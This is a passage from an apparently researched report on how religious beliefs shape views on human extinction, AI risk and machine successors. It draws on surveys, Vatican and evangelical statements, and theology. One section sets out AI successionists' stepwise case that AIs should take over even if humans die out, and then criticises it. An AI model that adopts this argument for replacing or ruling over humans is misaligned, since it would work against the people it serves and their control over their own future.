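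The links between the facets and people's responses to risk remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism and conservatism. They also checked religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking, and their model included participants' experience with the risk and their community's norms. These controls make it less likely that "divine causation" is just another name for being conservative or devout. The study can't show that changing someone's beliefs about the end of the world would change what they support, because the researchers randomised only the risk.

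The results also provide little evidence about AI in particular. The 1,409 people were spread over five kinds of risk, so only about 280 would have considered technology, a category that also included disinformation. Splitting them by religion leaves a few dozen people in a typical group.

### Why would anyone fight an end they welcome?

People who thought the end of the world would be good were more willing to tolerate global risks. Billet told DW that someone who expects a utopia, and a personal role in bringing it about, can put up with threats that distress other people. But the same people were also more willing to support extreme action against those threats. Billet and colleagues could not explain this, and Gabriele, who was not involved in the study, also found it counterintuitive.

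The actions listed may partly explain this. Martial law and the overthrow of the social order are themselves upheavals, so someone who thinks a better world will follow the collapse of this one might favour them whatever the risk. That person would not have the same reason to favour spending a tenth of GDP. If people who see the end as good support the spending as strongly as they support the overthrow, this explanation is wrong.

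The finding may also have a statistical explanation. Evangelicals and Muslims scored high both on divine causation and on seeing the end as good, but the two facets predict opposite attitudes toward extreme action. A model that includes both facets compares people who give God the same role but differ on whether the outcome will be good. Among people equally sure that God will end the world, those who look forward to it may be more committed to their religion's demands, including the demand to protect others. We could then infer little from the finding about the typical believer, in whom the two facets partly cancel out.

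A habit of agreeing with survey statements could also contribute, since people who agree with everything will appear both unusually tolerant of a risk and unusually keen on drastic measures to stop it, which would otherwise be an odd combination. This habit can't account for all the results, because such people would also agree that God will end the world, and that belief went with less support for action.

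### Will God let humanity die out?

Some believers think extinction cannot happen because God would prevent it. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. God governs history, and nothing happens to humanity unless God permits it.
2. God has a purpose for humanity that requires people to be alive until a time God has chosen.
3. If a war, a disease or a machine killed everyone before then, God's purpose would fail.
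4. God's purposes cannot fail.
5. So no war, disease or machine will kill everyone before the time God has chosen.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Most people in the West once took that conclusion for granted, as Torres recounts in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026). Christians and Jews can also point to Genesis, where God promises Noah never again to destroy all living things with a flood.

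Other believers deny that God's purpose requires people to stay alive on Earth. If God can raise the dead, God can complete any plan for humanity after the last person has died. They can add that the promise to Noah concerns a flood that God sends, and doesn't cover a war that people start. God has permitted plagues and genocides, so believers who appeal to God's protection need a reason to think it begins only when the last few people are in danger.

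Even if the conclusion is true, it gives no reason to relax about nuclear war, because a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave enough survivors for God's purpose. God might also preserve humanity through the efforts of people who work to prevent extinction, in which case those efforts are still necessary.

Few Americans seem to hold the simplest form of this view. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62% said an act of God was likely to end humanity, which placed it third of nine causes by likelihood. It ranked only sixth by concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics, climate change and AI.

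However, some respondents probably took "act of God" in the sense used in insurance contracts, as a natural disaster such as an earthquake. The believers among the 62% don't contradict the argument either, because it rules out only an end that comes before God's chosen time. Concern about an act of God also fell with age about as steeply as concern about AI, which was 60% among adults under 30 and 30% among those 65 and older. Older Americans are more religious on average, so religiosity alone doesn't make people afraid of what God will do.

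*It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (2016) reports five studies of people who believe in an immortal soul. In the first two, firm believers showed less resistance than other participants to an article predicting the end of humanity. If they trusted God to keep humanity alive, they should have resisted the prediction. They may have accepted it more readily because they expected their own souls to live on.

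In the other three studies, the researchers had participants think about symbolic immortality, which means living on through things like one's children, work or nation. Believers in the soul then became more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end. Unlike a soul, a family name or a body of work lasts only if humanity does. A believer who is calm about extinction when thinking of heaven may therefore be unwilling to believe it will happen when thinking of grandchildren.

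### If the end is fixed, why try to prevent it?

A different religious argument accepts that the end will come and concludes that prevention is useless:

1. God has fixed when and how the world will end.
2. Nothing people do can change what God has fixed.
3. There is no point in trying to change what cannot be changed.
4. So there is no point in trying to prevent the end of the world.

A believer who opposes a climate law or a limit on AI because God has fixed the end of the world must also believe that the danger in question is that end. Most believers can't be confident of that. In Pew Research Center's 2022 survey, half of evangelicals weren't sure whether Jesus would return in their lifetime, and another 21% thought he definitely or probably would not. If the end is set for the year 3000, a pandemic next year is an ordinary disaster that people can either prevent or fail to prevent.

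Believers also reply that God may have fixed the means along with the outcome. In the classic version of this argument, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus said that a sick man who is fated to recover may be fated to do so by calling a doctor, so fate gives him no reason to stay in bed and wait. Most of the Muslims who told Pew Research Center that they believe in fate belong to a tradition that also teaches free will. According to a saying attributed to Muhammad, a person holding a palm shoot when the last hour comes should plant it if they can, which implies that planting it is right even though nobody will eat the dates.

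Christian traditions differ on how much people can do about the end of the world. Gabriele suggests that Calvinists, who believe in predestination, have little room to influence sacred history, and that expecting the end might lead them to inaction. Medieval Catholics and Orthodox Christians thought they could help delay the end, for instance by supporting a divinely anointed king or reforming society. Billet's survey compared Catholics with mainline and evangelical Protestants, but these categories don't separate Calvinists from other Protestants, so it doesn't test Gabriele's suggestion.

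The best-known evidence that end-times belief discourages prevention concerns climate change. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) found that Americans who believe in Christian end-times theology were less likely to support policies against global warming. They explain this by how far ahead people look when judging what is good for society, not by a belief in fate. Cutting emissions costs money now and does most of its good decades later, so a person who expects the world to end before then has less reason to pay for it.

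*The Gospel of Climate Skepticism* describes how the evangelical pastor Mark Driscoll remarked that he drives an SUV, and critics accused him of a theology that treats the created world as disposable. It also cites a 2011 survey in which 67% of white evangelicals saw the severity of recent natural disasters as evidence of the biblical end times, and 52% saw it as evidence of climate change. These percentages add up to 119, so at least 19% saw it as evidence of both and found accepting the science of climate change compatible with expecting the end.

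Some Christians objected to Barker and Bearce's explanation. *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*, published at Religion & Liberty Online, called it absurd to conclude that people who expect Jesus to return don't care about future generations. But Barker and Bearce's claim is about averages, so it can be true even if many believers do care. A better objection is that end-times belief overlaps heavily with party. *Belief In Biblical End-Times Stifling US Climate Change Action* (Dolan, 2013) reports that 76% of Republicans in Barker and Bearce's 2006 sample believed in the Second Coming. Republicans have other reasons to oppose climate policy, and some conservative Christians distrust environmentalism as a drift towards nature worship. These influences are hard to separate using survey data from a single point in time.

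Billet and colleagues' results point to a different explanation. People who thought the end was close supported more action, although they should have supported less if a short future made people unwilling to pay for prevention. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* presents this finding as a challenge to earlier research. Support was lower among people who thought God would cause the end, as the argument from a fixed end would predict.

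The two studies may be compatible, because belief in the Second Coming is more about who will end the world than when. More than five times as many Americans expect Jesus to return someday as expect him to return in their lifetime. Barker and Bearce may therefore have attributed to the nearness of the end an effect that came from believing God will cause it. The studies also covered different risks and policies. Climate policy takes a long time to produce benefits, while spending a tenth of GDP on an approaching debt crisis or pandemic could produce them within a believer's remaining years, so a short time horizon could still matter for climate change alone.

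In other research on religion and climate, *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on end-times belief as mixed. It cites a study of mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse more as a chance for renewal than as destruction. Students who expect God to renew this Earth may feel more responsible for it than those who expect God to burn it. Randle and Eckersley's four-country survey found that people who expected extinction were as willing as others to work for a better future, which also counts against a simple link between expecting the end and giving up.

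### Traditions with cyclical time or rebirth

Stories about the end of the world also exist outside Christianity, Judaism and Islam. *Introduction—A Common Structure* notes that a standard index of the world's folklore has a class for them, "World calamities and renewals". Survey researchers have hardly studied the religions in which these calamities and renewals repeat. Billet and colleagues recruited only Christians, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, and Pew's American survey included too few Hindus and Buddhists to report their answers separately.

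In much Hindu and Buddhist thought, worlds arise, decay and arise again over immense periods. If a pollster asks when the world will end, a Hindu could reasonably answer about the present age or the whole universe, and the two answers would differ enormously. Whether the end will be good or bad is also an awkward question for people who believe that it has happened many times and will happen again. The scale's item on a supernatural cause would puzzle many Buddhists, who believe that worlds end but don't believe in a creator God.

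Belief in rebirth could make human extinction seem either less bad or worse. If people can be reborn as animals or in other realms, extinction would not end anyone's series of lives, and a believer might see little loss in it. But many Buddhists regard a human birth as a rare and precious chance to reach enlightenment. On that view, extinction would be far worse than the deaths alone because it would remove the best chance to escape suffering, perhaps for a very long time.

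No survey described so far shows which of these attitudes is more common. Indian participants in Hiromitsu and colleagues' seven-country study ranked the duty not to end humanity only ninth of twelve principles. This is not clear support for the relaxed view, because the researchers did not ask about religion and about 200 million Indians are Muslim. Researchers could usefully ask Hindus and Buddhists separately when they expect the present age to end, whether humans will exist afterwards, and whether it would matter if they did not.

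## Religious views of human uniqueness and of machines

Anthropocentrism is the view that humans have a special status above everything else. Ikari, Sato and colleagues explain in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* that Judaism, Christianity and Islam all give that status a religious basis. In Genesis, God makes humans in his own image and gives them dominion over other creatures. A saying attributed to Muhammad also describes God making humans in his image, and the Qur'an calls them God's deputies on Earth. Theologians call the doctrine that humans bear God's image *imago Dei*.

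Theologians disagree about what the image of God is. Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian who writes about AI, distinguishes three main answers: a capacity such as reason, the job of looking after the world for God, and a relationship with God and other people. If the image is reason, a machine that reasons might seem to have it. If it is a job, an AI that governed the planet wisely might seem to be doing it. A relationship with God is harder to claim for a machine because nobody could verify it.

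### The argument against machine heirs

A believer can argue from this doctrine that no machine could be an acceptable successor to humanity:

1. Human beings have a unique worth because God made them in God's image.
2. Only God can give that worth, and nothing that people build can have it or inherit it.
3. Beings with that worth are what matters most in the created world.
4. If machines replaced all humans, no such beings would remain.
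5. So a world of machines alone would lack what matters most, however capable the machines were.

The argument's premises don't involve intelligence, so a more intelligent machine would be no better as a successor. In Torres's terms, this is a further-loss view, and no AI could make up for the loss.

The argument doesn't show that machine successors would be worse than no successors at all. A person could accept all five steps and still slightly prefer a planet of machines that looked after the libraries to a planet of bare rock. To conclude that the machines would be worse, a believer needs a further premise, such as that machines would be usurping a place God gave to humans.

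### Official statements

The most detailed official treatment is the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments wrote and Pope Francis approved. It calls AI "a tool, not a person" and gives two kinds of reasons for the distinction.

Some of the Vatican's reasons concern ability. AI has no body, cannot feel empathy and "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", though the word "currently" leaves room for a future machine that can. The other reasons concern worth. The Vatican argues that a person's worth "does not depend on possessing specific skills" because it comes from being created in the image of God, so an unborn child or an unconscious patient has it in full. By the same reasoning, a machine would presumably not gain that worth even if it acquired every ability.

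But this reasoning also weakens the appeal to ability. If an unconscious patient has full dignity, a machine can't lack dignity merely because it feels nothing. A Catholic philosopher could reply that the patient still has a human nature, directed towards reason and love, even while an injury prevents the patient from exercising them. According to premise 2, no artefact could ever have such a nature. The Vatican takes the same position in a footnote about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, stating that even if it appeared truly intelligent, "it would still remain functional in nature".

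The note also discusses transhumanists, who want technology to free humans from their biological limits, and posthumanists, who expect and welcome technology changing us so much that we may no longer be human. The Vatican objects that both groups treat the body as an obstacle, when it is part of the person God made. It also warns that people who turn to AI as a being greater than themselves risk idolatry. In its view, they would be worshipping humanity, which would become "enslaved to its own work". The idolatry charge could supply the further premise needed to argue that machine heirs would be worse than an empty planet, although the passage is about how living people treat AI.

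The note mentions researchers who fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival and says that this danger "demands serious attention". It then calls the misuse of AI by malicious people the more pressing concern. A Catholic who follows the note closely would therefore reject machine successors but need not think them likely.

Pope Leo XIV has since addressed the subject in an encyclical, which carries more authority than a departmental note. The stated theme of *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on workers' rights in the industrial age.

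American evangelicals addressed replacement more directly in a 2019 statement of principles organised by the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention. The signatories denied that AI would ever have the same worth as people, who bear God's image. They also said they did not fear the future, because nothing humans make could thwart God's plan or supplant humanity. Their position combines premise 2 with the previous section's argument that God will not let humanity die out.

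Statements that several religions share are less specific. Jewish and Muslim representatives joined the Vatican in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics in January 2023, and Buddhist and other leaders signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024. Its principles, such as transparency and impartiality, concern how people should design and use AI, so someone could accept all of them and still think that machines should eventually succeed humans.

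### Replies from within the traditions

Many believers think that God wants humans to create. The Vatican describes technology as a way for people to collaborate with God in "perfecting the visible creation". The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner called the human being a "created co-creator". If making things is part of bearing God's image, making a new kind of mind might be the highest expression of that image.

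The usual answer to the co-creation argument is that a collaborator has to respect the purpose of the work. In Genesis, God puts humans in a garden to till and keep it, and they would not obviously fulfill that task by building a replacement and then disappearing. The argument therefore gives much stronger support to building intelligent machines than to letting them replace humans.

A stronger objection is that parents make new people who bear God's image, so human involvement in making something can't rule out that it bears God's image too. Catholics answer that parents contribute the body while God directly creates each soul, but then God could presumably create a soul for a machine too.

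Alan Turing had little patience with theology, but in the 1950 paper that introduced what is now called the Turing test, he argued that people who deny a machine could have a soul are placing a limit on God's power. He wrote that building such machines would no more usurp that power than having children does, because in both cases we would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

Turing's reply works against the claim that God *cannot* give a machine the status of a human, but it is less effective against the claim that we have no reason to expect God to do so. If humanity died out and left its place to machines, it would be relying on God to grant them a status that no scripture promises them and that nobody knows how to detect. A believer can therefore weaken premise 2 and still have a good reason not to take that risk.

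Jewish writers discussed artificial people long before computers existed. In a story in the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and returns him to dust. Centuries later, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered whether such a being, a golem, could count towards the ten people needed for communal prayer. He concluded that it could not. He also reasoned that Zeira's act was not murder, because the man had not come from a woman's womb. Modern chatbots would pass Zeira's test of conversation, so anyone who uses this tradition to exclude them will have to rely on Ashkenazi's point about origin.

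The Qur'an challenges the idea that humans are irreplaceable. The chapter that calls them deputies also warns that God could do away with them and bring a new creation. On this view, humans keep their status only as long as God wills. The warning does not give engineers permission to replace humans, since God would be the one replacing them.

Other believers might dispute premise 3, about what matters most. In Genesis, God calls the world good several times before any humans exist, so a world without them would not be worthless. The Vatican quotes Saint Bonaventure, who taught that God creates to show and share God's glory. Stars and oceans could go on showing that glory after humans were gone. A defender of premise 3 would answer that stars can't know or love God in return. Christians who expect the resurrection can also question premise 4. If the dead live with God, the beings who matter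 most would still exist, though not on Earth, and the main loss would be the people who were never born.

Buddhism has no creator God, so it does not teach that humans are made in God's image. The Buddha also taught that humans have no permanent soul. In Buddhism, a being's moral status depends on whether it is sentient, meaning that it can feel and suffer. In a conversation with scientists published in 1992, the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a stream of consciousness could one day enter a computer, and he joked that a scientist devoted to computers might be reborn in one.

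This makes machine successors possible in principle, but not necessarily desirable. If the machines felt nothing, nobody would be left on Earth to suffer or to reach enlightenment, and if they did feel, they might suffer as much as we do. A Buddhist would want to know whether they could feel before welcoming them. The answer would make no difference to someone who holds premise 2.

Religious transhumanists accept that humanity is important but expect technology to transform it. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, draw on the Mormon teaching that people can become like God, and see science as one of the means God has provided for this. They mostly hope that we ourselves will be the successors, changed and immortal. Such successors might still count as human under the broad definitions of humanity used by Bostrom and by Greaves and MacAskill. The Vatican's objection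 to despising the body would apply to some of these hopes, though a transhumanist can reply that Christians already expect God to give them transformed bodies.

### Religious belief and moral concern for robots

If the doctrine that humans are made in God's image shapes opinion, religious people in mainly Christian countries should show less moral concern for robots than less religious people there. Ikari and colleagues tested this with 1,802 adults in the United States, 62% of them Christian, and 1,979 in Japan, of whom 2% were Christian and about three-quarters said they were not religious. In Japan, they expected more religious people to show more concern for robots, because Shinto and Buddhist traditions distinguish less sharply between humans and other things.

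Participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots, then rated how acceptable it would be to mistreat a similar robot in 13 ways, such as shooting at it with a pellet gun, leaving it out in the rain or mocking its drawing. To measure religiosity without assuming a particular religion, the researchers asked about belief in God, spirits, souls, an afterlife and miracles, and about yearly visits to religious places.

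They also measured two values connected with religion. One was anthropocentrism, with items such as "Man is the most important species on earth". The other was animism, the attribution of spirit or inner life to objects and natural things, with items such as whether a handmade object contains part of its maker's soul and how far things like cars, fish and the wind have minds.

The table gives standardised regression coefficients. The figure of −0.22, for example, means that people one standard deviation higher on anthropocentrism scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on moral concern for robots, with other factors such as age, gender, education and empathy held equal. The two religiosity measures come from one model and the other three rows from another.

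| Measure | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Supernatural belief | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Visits to religious places | −0.02 (may be chance) | −0.02 (may be chance) |
| Anthropocentrism | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Animism | −0.07 | +0.19 |
| Empathic concern for other people | +0.32 | +0.25 |

Supernatural belief was associated with less concern for robots in the United States and more in Japan, as the researchers predicted, but both associations were tiny. The published results imply that belief accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation left unexplained by the other factors in each country, so it would be nearly impossible to tell a random believer from a random unbeliever by their answers about robots. Anthropocentrism accounted for about 5% in the United States, and animism for about 3% in Japan.

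When Ikari and colleagues put religiosity and the two values into a single model, the American coefficient for religiosity shrank to −0.02, which could easily be due to chance, while the coefficient for anthropocentrism stayed at −0.22. Religion may therefore lower Americans' concern for robots mainly by encouraging them to put humans first. But people who already put humans first may also be drawn to religions that agree with them.

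The researchers' measure of anthropocentrism also differs from the doctrine that humans are made in God's image. An atheist who admires human achievement could score very high on it. A Catholic who follows *Antiqua et Nova* should reject the item that the primary value of an animal or plant is its ability to serve human needs, since the Vatican condemns "distorted anthropocentrism" and says that created things have value beyond their usefulness. Asking people whether humans have a worth that no artifact could share would better measure belief in the doctrine.

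The result for animism in the United States is harder to explain. The researchers had predicted that people who see inner life in objects would care more about robots everywhere, but Americans who did so cared slightly less. Average animism scores were almost identical in the two countries, but the relationship between animism and concern for robots differed. Ikari and colleagues suggest that Americans may be uncomfortable with robots that seem too close to humans, but they didn't test this.

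Moral concern for robots also differs from acceptance of a machine successor. A person may think it cruel to throw stones at a robot and still be appalled by the idea of robots replacing humans, much as most people oppose cruelty to dogs without wanting dogs to replace us. Some of the scenarios are objectionable for other reasons too; for example, swerving to run over a roadside robot is dangerous driving.

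### Robot souls and robot rights in Britain

A survey by the think tank Theos and the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion comes closer to premise 2. YouGov questioned 5,153 British adults for it between May and June 2021. Waite and Spencer report in *Spiritual Silicon* that 5% agreed that "one day robots will have a soul", while 75% disagreed. On whether "one day we will have to extend human rights to robots", 17% agreed and 56% disagreed.

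There were only minor differences between Christians, people of other religions and people with none. How often people prayed made slightly more difference.

| How often people pray | Robots will have souls: agree | Disagree | We will have to give robots rights: agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly or more | 6% | 80% | 16% | 63% |
| Occasionally | 5% | 76% | 14% | 58% |
| Never | 5% | 74% | 18% | 54% |

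People who prayed often were less likely than others to be undecided about whether robots would have souls, so they were more likely to reject the idea and also slightly more likely to accept it. Among those who gave an opinion, about 7% of people who prayed often and 6% of people who never prayed thought robots would have souls. Religious practice seems to give people a firmer view about souls without much changing which view they hold. As expected, people who prayed often were slightly less likely to support rights for robots, at about 20% of those with an opinion, compared with 25% for people who never prayed.

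Believers and unbelievers can reject the idea of robot souls for opposite reasons. A Christian may think God gives souls only to humans, while an atheist may think nobody has one. The survey results fit this explanation. Of all respondents, 51% strongly disagreed that robots would have souls, compared with 62% of those who definitely believed in life after death. Those who definitely did not believe in it also rejected the idea more firmly than average. The question about souls is therefore a poor test of whether religion makes people oppose machines.

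Most surprisingly, 12% of people who took the Bible as the literal word of God thought robots would one day have souls, compared with 5% of those who thought it inspired but not literal. Among people who took the Qur'an literally, the figure was 11%. Waite and Spencer suggest that literalists may believe God can give a soul to anything God chooses, which is close to Turing's argument.

The two literalist groups had only 169 and 149 members, so about 20 people in the first and 16 in the second agreed. A few careless respondents who agree with everything could account for much of that, especially on an opt-in panel such as YouGov's. People with more literal or more positive views of the Bible also tended to resist robot rights, whereas someone who really expected robots to have souls would probably support them.

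The rights question is also hard to interpret because the phrase "We will have to" mixes a forecast with a judgement. Someone who dreads robot rights but expects campaigners to win them could agree. Answers varied more with age than with religion. Among people under 30, 27% agreed, ten points above the national figure.

The same survey asked about machines in roles that people now fill, a small-scale version of replacement. Waite and Spencer's *Drivers?* reports that 24% of non-religious people would consider getting an AI companion, compared with 14% of Christians and 16% of Muslims. This fits the Vatican's warning that people who replace human relationships with technology exchange real relationships for a lifeless image.

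But Christians were also more reluctant than non-religious people to get into a self-driving car, by 65% to 53%, although no church teaches against self-driving cars. Older people were warier of both cars and companions, and Waite and Spencer note, in discussing the cars, that British Christians are older on average than non-religious people. Age could explain much of the Christian gap on companions too. It doesn't explain the Muslim figure well, because British Muslims are a young group. Religion made no difference to whether people would prefer a robot surgeon, although 56% of the public rejected the idea.

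### Religion and fear of AI

The doctrine that humans are made in God's image doesn't clearly predict how much believers will fear AI. They have reason to worry more if humans are irreplaceable, since losing them would be worse, but less if God will protect them. The Southern Baptist statement of 2019 took the view that God will protect humans.

Lay evangelicals may be less calm about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, 61% of Americans agreed that AI could threaten the future of humanity. Among evangelical Christians, 32% strongly agreed, compared with 24% of other Christians. Some evangelicals may have seen AI as another sign of the end times.

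Politics may account for part of the gap. White evangelicals mostly vote Republican, and in the same poll 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 thought AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. To test the effect of religion fairly, researchers would need to compare evangelicals with other Christians who vote the same way. They would also need to ask separately how likely people think the danger is and how bad they think it would be if machines took our place. The doctrine bears mainly on the second question, but the poll covered only the threat.

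## Who would accept a machine successor

Researchers do not appear to have published a survey in which they directly asked a representative sample whether a machine successor would be acceptable. They have asked related questions, such as whether to ban sentient AI, keep humans in control or let AI set public policy. The answers suggest that most Americans would reject a machine successor. They are much weaker evidence of how acceptance varies with religion, politics or age, and they provide almost no evidence about other countries.

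### People who want machines to take over

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and calls those who share this outlook AI successionists. Before that name was in use, the roboticist Hans Moravec called the AIs that would replace us "the children of our minds", in a passage that Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that succession is coming and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting.

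Faggella's case, set out in steps, is roughly this:

1. Consciousness, and the moral value that comes with it, may be the most precious thing in the universe.
2. Humanity matters because it carries consciousness.
3. AIs could spread consciousness much further than humans can, and have better experiences.
4. So we should let AIs take over, even if humans die out.

Step 3 assumes that AIs can be conscious. If they can't, handing them the planet would extinguish the consciousness Faggella wants to spread. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the other steps, because AIs could spread through the galaxy while humans kept the Earth. A successionist needs to add that humans would get in the way, or that AIs would make better use of the resources humans need.

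Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, disputes step 2, arguing that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us". A successionist can reply that conscious AIs would be valuable to themselves too. But Samuel doesn't need to show that humans are worth more than AIs, just as parents don't need to believe their child is the best in the world to refuse to swap that child for a happier one.

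Vox also states that most people are "definitely not okay" with human replacement. This is probably true, but the article cites no survey.

### Expectation, rights and government

A person can expect a machine successor without accepting one, or think superhuman AI is impossible but agree that it would make a good successor.

People can support AI rights or feel moral concern for robots without accepting a machine successor. They can also accept a successor without supporting AI rights, since someone who cares only about the progress of science might welcome machines that feel nothing and need no protection.

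Letting AI run a government comes closer to accepting a machine successor, because it resembles AI rule. But a voter may want an AI to set tax policy as a civil servant, because they think it would serve people better than human officials do, and expect to take the power back if it doesn't.

People who accept a machine successor can mean different things by it. Faggella prefers machines to a living humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, includes a more modest position, that machines could carry human knowledge beyond Earth even if biological humans die. Someone who holds this position may see the machines as a backup and still do everything possible to keep people alive.

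### Three hard cases

A researcher at a major AI company told Vox that it would be fine if humans didn't survive, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. This acceptance seems to depend on the AIs inheriting human culture. We could test that by asking about a machine civilisation that was just as happy and clever but had never heard of us. Someone who would mind only that civilisation replacing us cares about human culture, and should want to know whether the AIs that inherited it would value it or merely store it. Someone who would welcome either civilisation is closer to Faggella.

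Uploading, in which a computer program would reproduce a particular person's mind, is harder to classify. If the program is that person, the people in a world of uploads have survived and may not have been replaced at all, but if it is only a copy, everyone has died and machines with our memories have taken our place. So two people who agree about machine heirs can still disagree about uploading, because they have different views of what it takes for a person to survive.

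The third case is AI rule, where the main objection is that humans lose control. Someone who cares mainly about human welfare could accept a kind and competent AI government forever, but someone who thinks humans should decide their own future would reject it however well it governed, and might consider it little better than extinction.

### Banning sentient AI

The longest-running American data come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research group, began in 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. These percentages exclude people who answered "no opinion". In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

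*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* covers some of the hard cases and gives these results for 2023.

| Development | Response |
|---|---|
| Sentient AI | 70% support a global ban |
| AI-enhanced humans | 71% support a global ban |
| Robot-human hybrids | 72% support a global ban |
| Uploading human minds to computers | 59% oppose it |

People are no less opposed to enhanced humans and hybrids than to machine heirs, which suggests that they don't object to machine heirs mainly because no humans would be left. Merging with AI, which some technologists offer as a way for humanity to continue, is about as unpopular as creating sentient AI. But these respondents may have been willing to ban anything that sounded strange. The lower figure for uploading is not directly comparable, since opposing something is different from wanting a worldwide ban on it.

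Support for a ban on sentient AI is an imperfect measure of opposition to a machine successor. Some people may want the ban to protect AIs from suffering. A successor also doesn't have to be sentient, so a ban would leave open the bleakest version, in which machines that feel nothing replace humans. And the third of respondents who don't support a ban may want useful machines rather than a successor.

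Support for a ban also depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Among the public, 31% agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Among those who took a side, 43% supported a ban, still far below the AIMS figures. One possible reason is that the survey used and defined the term "subjective experience", which sounds less like science fiction than a sentient robot.

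Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 31% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. The people who might build a machine successor are evidently much less opposed than the public to one of its likely features.

### Religion and politics in the ban surveys

In the same study, religious members of the public were more supportive of bans and regulation, while right-wing respondents were less supportive of regulation. The result for religion is what we would expect if believers think machines cannot share human worth. The result for politics is harder to interpret, because a question about regulating AI also measures attitudes to government. A conservative might find the idea of a conscious machine abhorrent but not trust the federal government to ban it.

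The 2024 AIMS wave provides indirect evidence on ideology. Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questions to 1,099 Americans from several commercial panels, matched to the census, and to 1,510 from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The Prolific group was about a third of a point more liberal on a five-point scale. The researchers then calculated how much of the two groups' difference in attitudes came from politics and how much from other characteristics, such as age, income and experience with AI.

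Their figures imply that very conservative people would score only about 0.1 points higher than very liberal people on caution about sentient AI (average 4.8), but about two-thirds of a point lower on how well people should treat sentient AIs (average 4.0). So liberals seem to want better treatment for any sentient AIs that might exist, but seem hardly more willing to create them. These are rough estimates from a table that the researchers drew up for another purpose.

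The comparison tested whether Prolific users could stand in for the general public, and they couldn't. The two groups differed on 82% of the questions, and support for the ban was 57% on Prolific compared with 66% in the main sample. Prolific users had more education, and 36% of them had no religion, compared with 22% of the main sample. Differences in the measured characteristics explained less than a tenth of the gap in caution. The main sample has limits too, since it also came from opt-in panels.

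### Substratism and techno-animism

Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement called effective accelerationism, wrote that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The opposite attitude, substratism, is giving a being less moral weight because it is made of silicon rather than living tissue. Strong substratists have reason to reject machine heirs, because they would think a planet full of machines contained little that matters.

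In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) tested which attitudes predict how much people care about AIs. They analysed answers from 283 Americans on Prolific, mostly young and liberal-leaning. Participants rated how much mind AIs have now and will have in future, whether AI feelings are worth as much as human ones, and whether they would support AI rights. They could also give some of a $2 bonus to charities that try to reduce the suffering of nonhumans.

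Four factors best predicted how much moral consideration people gave AIs. Substratism predicted less, while being a science fiction fan, feeling positive emotions towards AIs, and techno-animism (animism applied to technology) predicted more. One item used to measure techno-animism was "The boundaries between humanity, nature, and technology are vague and interchangeable." Demographic characteristics explained 10% of the variation in how much mind people expected future AIs to have. A habit of thinking about the long term added no predictive power.

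The result for substratism is partly circular, because one item on that scale is "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", and anyone who agrees with it will naturally give AIs less moral consideration. The result for techno-animism is more informative, though it seems to conflict with the finding by Ikari and colleagues that animist Americans cared slightly less about robots. The two teams measured different beliefs. A person can think the wind has a mind without thinking that the line between people and machines is vague, and the second belief is the one that would make a machine successor seem like part of the family.

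Pauketat and Anthis also came close to asking about succession with the item "Robots/AI should be able to evolve independently of humanity." They had included it in a scale of threats to human identity, alongside items such as whether robots challenge the essence of being human, but dropped it because it didn't fit with the rest. Judging by their reliability figures, answers to it were almost unrelated to answers to the other three items. In this small sample, people who felt that robots threatened human identity were about as likely as anyone else to think AIs should evolve on their own. Fear of AI may therefore be a poor measure of whether people would accept a successor, although this evidence comes from a single item in one study.

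### "AI should serve people, not replace them"

In a February 2026 Future of Life Institute poll, likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. In one pair, 80% preferred the statement that began "AI should serve people, not replace them", and 10% preferred the other (*AI Principles*, 2026).

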